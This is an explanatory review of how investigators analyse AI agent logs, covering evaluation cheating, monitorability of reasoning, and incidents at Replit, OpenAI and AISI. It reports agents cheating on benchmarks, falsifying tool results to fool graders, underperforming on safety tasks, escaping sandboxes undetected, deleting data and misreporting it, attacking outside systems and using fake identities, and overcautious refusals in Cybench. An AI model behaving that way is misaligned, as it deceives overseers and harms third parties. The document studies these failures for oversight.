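*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), from UK AISI and several other organisations, describes a standard procedure. Researchers define a question, put the logs in a database, read a sample, and narrow the question to something they can observe. They then write a scanner, a program or AI model that looks for it in every log, and check the scanner against labels made by hand before using its results.

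Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. The agents scored lower than expected. In some low-scoring transcripts, they had refused a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. This narrowed the question from whether the evaluation had worked to how often agents refused.

The first scanner searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It missed refusals phrased in other ways, so the researchers replaced it with an AI model that read the whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The model chose one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript. Scanners also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them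 cite the messages they rely on.

On 400 hand-labelled transcripts, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanning model, so it's unclear which produced these scores. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher did all the labelling. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human readers for more subjective properties. After reviewing the errors, they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They then tested the new version on the same labelled set, so the results don't show how well it would do on fresh transcripts.

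The choice of transcripts to label matters as much as the number. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of the shop's 10,000 refund runs. Reading those 200 shows how many flags are correct, but not how many faulty runs the scanner missed. If 1% of the other 9,800 runs have the fault it looks for, it has missed 98, and a random sample of 100 unflagged runs would contain only one on average. Dubois and colleagues list several open questions, including how many labels are enough, how much a scanner's results vary when the scan is repeated, and how quickly its accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

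### What a pass rate can hide

A state check reduces a run to a pass or a fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that people draw three conclusions from such scores that they can test only by reading the logs. The researchers read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from other evaluators.

| Conclusion drawn from the score | How it can be wrong | Examples from logs |
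|---|---|---|
| The agent has the ability being tested | Shortcuts raise the score; faulty tools and graders lower it | Agents fixed bugs by finding a later version of the code. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, another agent benchmark |
| The ability will carry over to real work | The test leaves out things that matter in practice | Maintainers would not accept about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests |
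| The agent is safe to use | The score doesn't show harm along the way | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

The purpose of a transcript search determines which errors matter. Someone looking for runs in which a coding agent deleted a database will get few flagged runs and can check each one by hand, so the main danger is missing a case. Someone estimating how often a behaviour leads to failure also has to limit false alarms.

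Kirgis and colleagues tried the approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which the benchmark scores mainly by comparing databases. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of five attempts at a task:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{5}}{\binom{n_i}{5}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ the number of attempts at task $i$, and $c_i$ the number that succeeded. A task with exactly five attempts adds 1 to the sum if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise.

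The researchers first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse, since that pattern suggests a fault in the task. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, while Princeton's page on the benchmark lists 24. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database, a tool or the grading was wrong. For example, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

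Removing the faulty tasks, which made up exactly half of the total, raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But the search started with tasks that agents usually failed, and removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise the average, so the result depends on the accuracy of the hand check. An earlier review by researchers at Amazon gives the hand check some support, since 20 of the 24 tasks that review flagged were among the 25 judged faulty.

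The AI judges were not accurate enough to do this alone. The hand check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. A team that relied on GPT-5 would have discarded 12 sound tasks and kept two faulty ones.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant a forbidden credit, refund or upgrade. A database comparison would normally fail such a run, but it would also fail an agent that refused a refund the policy allows, so a failing score doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

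Kirgis and colleagues respond to two objections to reading agents' logs. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that the AI judges that read the logs are also unreliable. They accept that the judges are imperfect, but argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out the task, and cheaper than running more tests.

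### Cheating in evaluation logs

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its evaluation logs for shortcuts. Several AI reviewers read each transcript along with the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

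CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench exercise by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents looked up newer versions of the code they were meant to fix. CAISI estimates that agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Checking the result can't detect either shortcut, because a copied flag, for example, is identical to one the agent worked out.

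CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. NIST explains that such a solution can make a score misleading even if the agent misunderstood the rules. A reviewer therefore only has to determine from the transcript how the agent got its answer, which is easier than determining what it intended.

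The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises with a defined scope and rules. All five models tested tried to cheat, for example by searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the exercise or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That is far above CAISI's percentages, but AISI tested newer models and counted failed attempts as well as successes.

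AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that found the attempts can miss some. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed using cheating they had found by hand. That estimate can't account for kinds of cheating that the staff also failed to recognise. The rates are lower bounds only if nearly all of the monitor's flags are correct, since false alarms would raise the rates. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those scores.

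AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may both be right, because the agents in the second experiment had no honest way to pass.

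### Reasoning as evidence of intent

Written reasoning can show whether an agent misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with some safeguards off, and found that it sometimes attacked software outside its assigned scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and went ahead anyway. Without that reasoning, its actions would suggest that it thought it had approval.

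In the cheating study, AISI also found that some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. But models often wrote nothing about the action. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning to write before each step, rarely wrote any for the step that the monitor classified as cheating. AISI couldn't examine this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

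When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and less than half the time they described it as wrong. AISI thinks some of them may have believed that the action was allowed.

Written reasoning can also lack a visible decision when the behaviour unfolds over a whole session. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to their account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misaligned. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when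 the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

That comparison shows that the description affected the work, which no single transcript could have established, but it doesn't show why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as suspicious and does them poorly instead of refusing openly.

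### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes a cause of its answer by introducing that cause themselves. In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases on average and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and left out the hint.

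Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may still be useful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never refers to it. For example, a hint towards answer C might lead a model to work through C first, and those steps could still be a fair record of how it reached its answer. Exame reports that for some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

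Omissions and false justifications in an agent's written reasoning cause different problems for a reviewer. If the refund agent skips an identity check because the customer seemed impatient and never mentions this, the reviewer can still see from its tool calls that the check is missing. If the agent falsely writes that an earlier message confirmed the customer's identity, the reviewer may accept the explanation and not look for that message.

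### Hard problems without written working

Written reasoning is most useful for monitoring when a model can't do the task without it. A person can multiply two small numbers in their head but needs paper for a long calculation, and a model may likewise have to write down intermediate steps on harder tasks. If it can do more of the work in its activations, less of that work has to appear in the text.

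AISI measures this with mathematics problems that the model must answer without written working. It rates each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese-language outlet 凤凰网, reports that in the December results GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

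Both times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model took. The test measures what a model can do when it is made to answer without writing out its reasoning, and doesn't show that it would leave out its reasoning by choice. A competition problem has a short, definite answer, so the result doesn't establish that a model could plan many steps of work in an unfamiliar computer system without writing the plan down. The result does weaken a safety argument that some developers might use, that a monitor would see any difficult plan because the model would have to write it down.

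*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, identifies one possible cause as recurrent depth, a design change that lets a model repeat some of its internal computation before producing the next token. Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth. OpenAI believes it has done minimal damage to monitorability so far, but the post's author is less confident.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, and that AISI gives no figure for how often they omit such content in ordinary use. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

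### When reading the reasoning made a monitor worse

More evidence can also mislead a monitor. In an AISI security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records compared or explain why the monitor got worse. Seven and 19 misses in 37 records would give those percentages, and so would 700 and 1,900 in 3,700, but the larger sample would give a far more precise estimate. The percentages also cover only misses. If the monitor also flagged fewer harmless runs, the reasoning may have made it less likely to flag any run rather than worse at telling good runs from bad ones.

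A plausible explanation is that the reasoning made the violation look innocent to the monitor. Similarly, Setia and colleagues found that their judge gathered less evidence once it had the transcript. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main sign that something has gone wrong.

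AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model did the monitoring in both conditions, but a model may be especially likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. AISI could do only limited testing of this with other monitors because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

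*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that read only actions in practical settings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the same work, reports that the advantage can be large. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning had not made models materially harder to monitor at the scale tested.

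That work covers a much wider set of tests than the simulation, so it is better evidence of the usual effect of reading the reasoning. But it dates from December 2025, before GPT-6 Astra, and that effect may not hold for newer models. In the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It is also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Mowshowitz notes that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch certain sabotage and escape attempts.

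A developer could also flag a violation whenever either judge reports one, as Setia and colleagues do. In AISI's simulation, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations but probably raised more false alarms.

*Monitoring Monitorability* suggests that a developer could instead replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and leave more text to check, but it uses more computing power overall.

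### Forecasts of declining oversight

AISI had predicted some of this decline in its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. Taylor's summary describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, mainly because of larger-scale training, more capable models, greater autonomy in complicated environments, and new model designs.

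According to the report, written reasoning is currently the most informative source for monitoring, but it is under significant pressure. Monitoring actions is a minimum safeguard, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but isn't enough by itself. Both could become less effective if new designs lead models to store memories or communicate in vectors instead of text. These are judgements rather than measurements. In the report, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research.

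The experts disagreed about several of the assumptions behind these forecasts:

- Whether designs that reason in vectors will replace those that reason in text. If they do, transcripts will contain much less reasoning to read.
- How far models will develop concepts that people don't share, and how much this will matter.
- Whether misbehaviour in a staged temptation is meaningful evidence about a model.
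- Whether training a model to be honest with overseers will carry over to real use, or only teach it to behave well in training.

Taylor, writing for himself in May, thought overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, either from their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. AISI's cheating results two months later make admissions look less dependable, though a model that thinks its shortcut is allowed may not be deliberately misbehaving.

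By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The evidence includes tests of a monitor that sees only a model's actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. 凤凰网 reports that the model got out of the weakest simulated sandbox without alerting the monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

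*Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative evidence, such as written reasoning, out of training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. A monitor reading that reasoning would then report an improvement, and developers could detect the mistake only by using evidence they had kept out of training.

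## What investigators could establish after real incidents

In a controlled test, the researcher has usually planted the fault or recorded the correct final state. After a real incident, investigators have to work out what happened from whatever records survive, and the first one they have is often the agent's own account.

### A database the agent said was gone

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and runs software for its users. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

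When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and told him he couldn't undo it. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the platform's rollback function worked and used it to recover the data.

The agent had claimed more damage than it had done, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, gave some reason to doubt the agent's claim, since it lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the same passage refers to the development environment, and the agent had deleted live data, so the only way to find out was to try the rollback.

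Nobody has established publicly why the agent was wrong. Lemkin thought it had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery option, and the database looks the same in both cases. A full transcript might show whether the agent had looked up the rollback function before it answered, but the public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent also said it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty, but that explanation deserves no more trust than its false claim about the rollback. Gizmodo reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to determine what had happened.

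### Linking OpenAI's agents to an attack

A year later, investigators had far more evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and many agents shared. They found they could leave messages for each other there.

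METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

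An agent's answer to an ExploitGym task is a short string, so reading the answers would not have revealed an attack on another company. The early signs came from OpenAI's infrastructure, where a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network on 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had brought Artifactory down, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that indicated the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

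Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to an outside account where agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation found that an attacker had them. The investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The two companies linked the incidents by matching these records, without needing to know anything about the agents' reasoning.

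OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be right, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, responders knew about the message board, but the run continued.

### How much of the record investigators had

METR worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so METR checked how much was missing by having an AI agent search them for the action that wrote each of 100 random messages from the board.

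The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent that probably wrote the message, or a script the agent had left running, but not the action itself. In most of these cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) had erased that part of the record. One message remained unexplained.

METR concludes that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. This is consistent with a separate estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what these agents did after they found the board. But the sample was small, and tracing 93 of 100 messages is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

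The same method had shown earlier that METR's evidence was badly incomplete.

| Transcripts available | Messages checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, found by searching for signs of the break-in | 15 about the Hugging Face attack | METR traced 3 to an agent; OpenAI later traced 6 |
| The same 285 | About 300 about the attack, checked by OpenAI | 25% traced to an agent |
| About 1,300, most of them found by searching for use of the board | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to the exact action, 6 more to a probable author |

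OpenAI supplied the larger set after the first two checks. Without it, METR would have based its account on a minority of the relevant activity. METR learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some of their tool calls. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a group project, was part of two agents' names.

Message tracing measures coverage of one board, but agents also communicated elsewhere in Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. There is no comparable figure for the outside services. The sample could include only actions that agents wrote about on the board.

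The copy of the board might also be incomplete. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it thinks significant deletions are unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from after 13 July, so it could not check what agents did with the administrator access.

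### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. Investigators could therefore see the order of events within one agent's run but not across hundreds of runs.

METR therefore looked for moments when a tool result happened to contain the current time, for example because the agent had asked the computer for the date. It estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If step $a$ happened at time $t_a$ and step $b$ at time $t_b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is:

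$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k - a}{b - a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

If step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30, for example, step 120 gets an estimated time of 14:10.

To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the accuracy for a typical action, because known times tend to cluster and the test covered only places that had them. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions for METR, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

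Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly affect a graph of activity per hour, but they can change which agent appears to have done something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method later spread across the board. METR suggests that these agents didn't publicise their methods well, or that the estimated times are wrong. METR thinks one apparent case, dated before the board existed, is probably a mistake.

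### Transcripts with false tool results

Tool results are normally the most trustworthy part of a transcript, but in this incident some agents gained control over what their tools appeared to do. METR found clear evidence that the agent had falsified a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These transcripts showed a command or result that differed from what had actually happened.

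The agents did this because they mistakenly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without breaking into the target programs. They had worked out how to calculate the flags that way, but OpenAI ran no such grader. In the reasoning that METR examined, whenever agents discussed altering their transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated grader, not people.

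Some of the falsified calls were easy to recognise because the result didn't fit the command. In one transcript, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the tool immediately returned "SPOOFTEST". The agent then wrote in its reasoning, with some excitement, that the spoof had worked. In another case, a file that a command should have created was missing afterwards. A state check is meant to detect this kind of contradiction.

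The reasoning was useful evidence partly because the agents hadn't tried to disguise it. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the grader and found none. METR isn't sure why the agents assumed a grader would read their actions but not their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read both might have been more careful.

The 7% figure is probably too low. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified calls. The later search, specifically for tampering, still missed some, including those by the agent that had started the message board. METR also searched for agents that were interested in altering their transcripts, whether or not they succeeded. It found clear interest in at least 20% of them, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found it in around 50%.

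All the falsified calls that METR found were small tests, and obvious once someone looked at them. A well-made fake would match what the command should have returned, so Huang's result implies that nobody could detect it from the tool record alone. METR thinks such cases are unlikely, reasoning that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to tampering that leaves no trace, and that it would have seen some attempts in between. The argument is sensible, but it depends on searches that had already missed some of the crude tests. A stronger check would compare the transcripts with a separate record that the agents couldn't alter.

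Some agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts by editing or deleting log files they could reach. METR's transcripts were unaffected because they came from a different logging system, and METR found no agent that had changed an earlier entry.

### AI analysts reading AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people couldn't read them in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but found the messages and reasoning hard to understand without a lot of context, and often had to accept the agents' analysis.

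Some of the errors took a while to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR searched for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack, only three to six of the ten hits were genuine.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR worries that this tendency makes its overall picture of the agents' motives too charitable.

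GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. It might therefore have shielded other agents in its analysis. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident it would have caught any.

These weaknesses affect findings about agents' motives more than findings that match a message to an action. A person can check a match by comparing the two texts, but judging why an agent joined the attack requires interpretation. The analysts labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as wanting information about the grader or access to it, but METR had no time to inspect those labels carefully. METR believes a competent human reader with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, though no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

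### Comparing METR's account with OpenAI's

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. METR hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its agreed scope. OpenAI had server and network evidence that METR lacked, so it could establish, for example, that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR relied on the two companies for these technical details and concentrated on how the agents reasoned and cooperated.

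METR found that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat after getting an impossible task, and OpenAI's findings fit this well. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The server logs and the agents' reasoning also complement each other on when the board began. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, when its logs show an agent creating a directory in Artifactory. METR reports that the agent behind the main board first created several directories as experiments and wrote its first message, a request for help, about seven hours after discovering that it could do so. That was around 23:00. Both accounts can be right if the entry at 16:01 was one of the experiments. A log shows that an agent created a directory, but investigators need the directory's name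 or the agent's reasoning to tell why.

The two reports are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false tool results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered an entry after the system logged it, which would be consistent with METR's findings. Or its graders and monitors may use different logs from those transcripts. OpenAI doesn't explain which. In the first case, a monitor reading an accurate record of a false result would still be misled.

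OpenAI and METR also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. METR's analysts classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the agents they assessed. For about 30%, the main motive was finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. But METR says the two motives were often hard to separate, and an agent might want another agent's transcript for either purpose. The agents' reasoning does show that many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

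### An alert from network traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident during its own testing the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks that the agents had to break into. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

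On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they searched every run using automated scans and expert review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

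In the most serious case, the agent used fake identities it had created to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who looked only at the project page after that would have seen a misleading record.

Investigators learned of the problem from a network alert and established its extent from the transcripts. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If the agent had reached GitHub over an ordinary connection, the general monitoring might have missed it, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now introducing one.

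In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in recent incidents of this kind was that nobody was monitoring the agents. That describes AISI's case better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's security tools raised alerts in June and early July, which responders investigated without recognising how serious the activity was.

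AISI hasn't established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was part of the test, and calls the evidence so far mixed. It also can't attribute the behaviour to one cause. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law notes that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

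### Why these cases don't give a rate

AISI's figures work out to about 8% of runs overall (10 of 122), and the counts for each model imply 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). These percentages aren't reliable as general rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent. If that agent had behaved differently, the total might have been far lower.

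Agents influenced each other even more in the OpenAI incident. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack after reading about it there, so this is closer to one event than to 533 separate decisions. The 90% figure also leaves out agents that never found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied transcripts chosen because they showed use of the board or signs of the break-in. Investigators can use such a sample to learn what those agents did, but not to estimate how often an agent starts to misbehave.

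The conditions were also unusual in both cases, because the agents had instructions to hack something and their developers' usual safeguards were off. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that calling this "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made it possible. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That result is preliminary, but it suggests that a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another.

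The Replit deletion became public because the user noticed the damage and posted about it. Nobody knows how many similar deletions other users did not notice or did not make public. The larger incidents have the same selection problem, since OpenAI and AISI could investigate only activity that someone had detected. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

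## Records and access needed to check an agent's work

An audit of old runs depends on what someone recorded at the time. A shop can query its payment system months later to find out whether a refund exists, but by then it can no longer copy the database as it was before the agent started or save reasoning that the harness discarded. Investigators also need permission to read the surviving records, which the company under investigation often holds.

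### What to record before and during a run

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep so that investigators can find the cause of an incident. The list covers activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools, including each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. This table applies the paper's advice to the refund agent.

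| Record | When to capture it | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Before the run | Was the coffee subscription active when the agent began? |
| Tool calls, as requested and as executed | At every call | Did the model ask for the wrong amount, or did other software change it? |
| Who acted, and with whose permission | At every call | Did the agent, a subagent or a member of staff issue the refund? |
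| Versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools | At the start and at every update | Did an update introduce the fault? |
| Timestamps | At every event | Did the refund come before or after the customer withdrew the request? |
| Written reasoning | As the model produces it | Did the agent's plan take the error message into account? |
| Activations, or the exact tokens and the model's weights | During the run | Can a probe examine the run later? |

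The model's request can differ from the command that runs. Suppose the model requests a £40 refund, but a faulty program between the model and the payment service changes the amount to £4,000. A log of requests alone would make the payment service look responsible. The recorder designed in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore stores the proposed action, the command that ran and its effects in separate fields. Other fields record which safety rules were applied to the action, who approved it, and which agent delegated the work.

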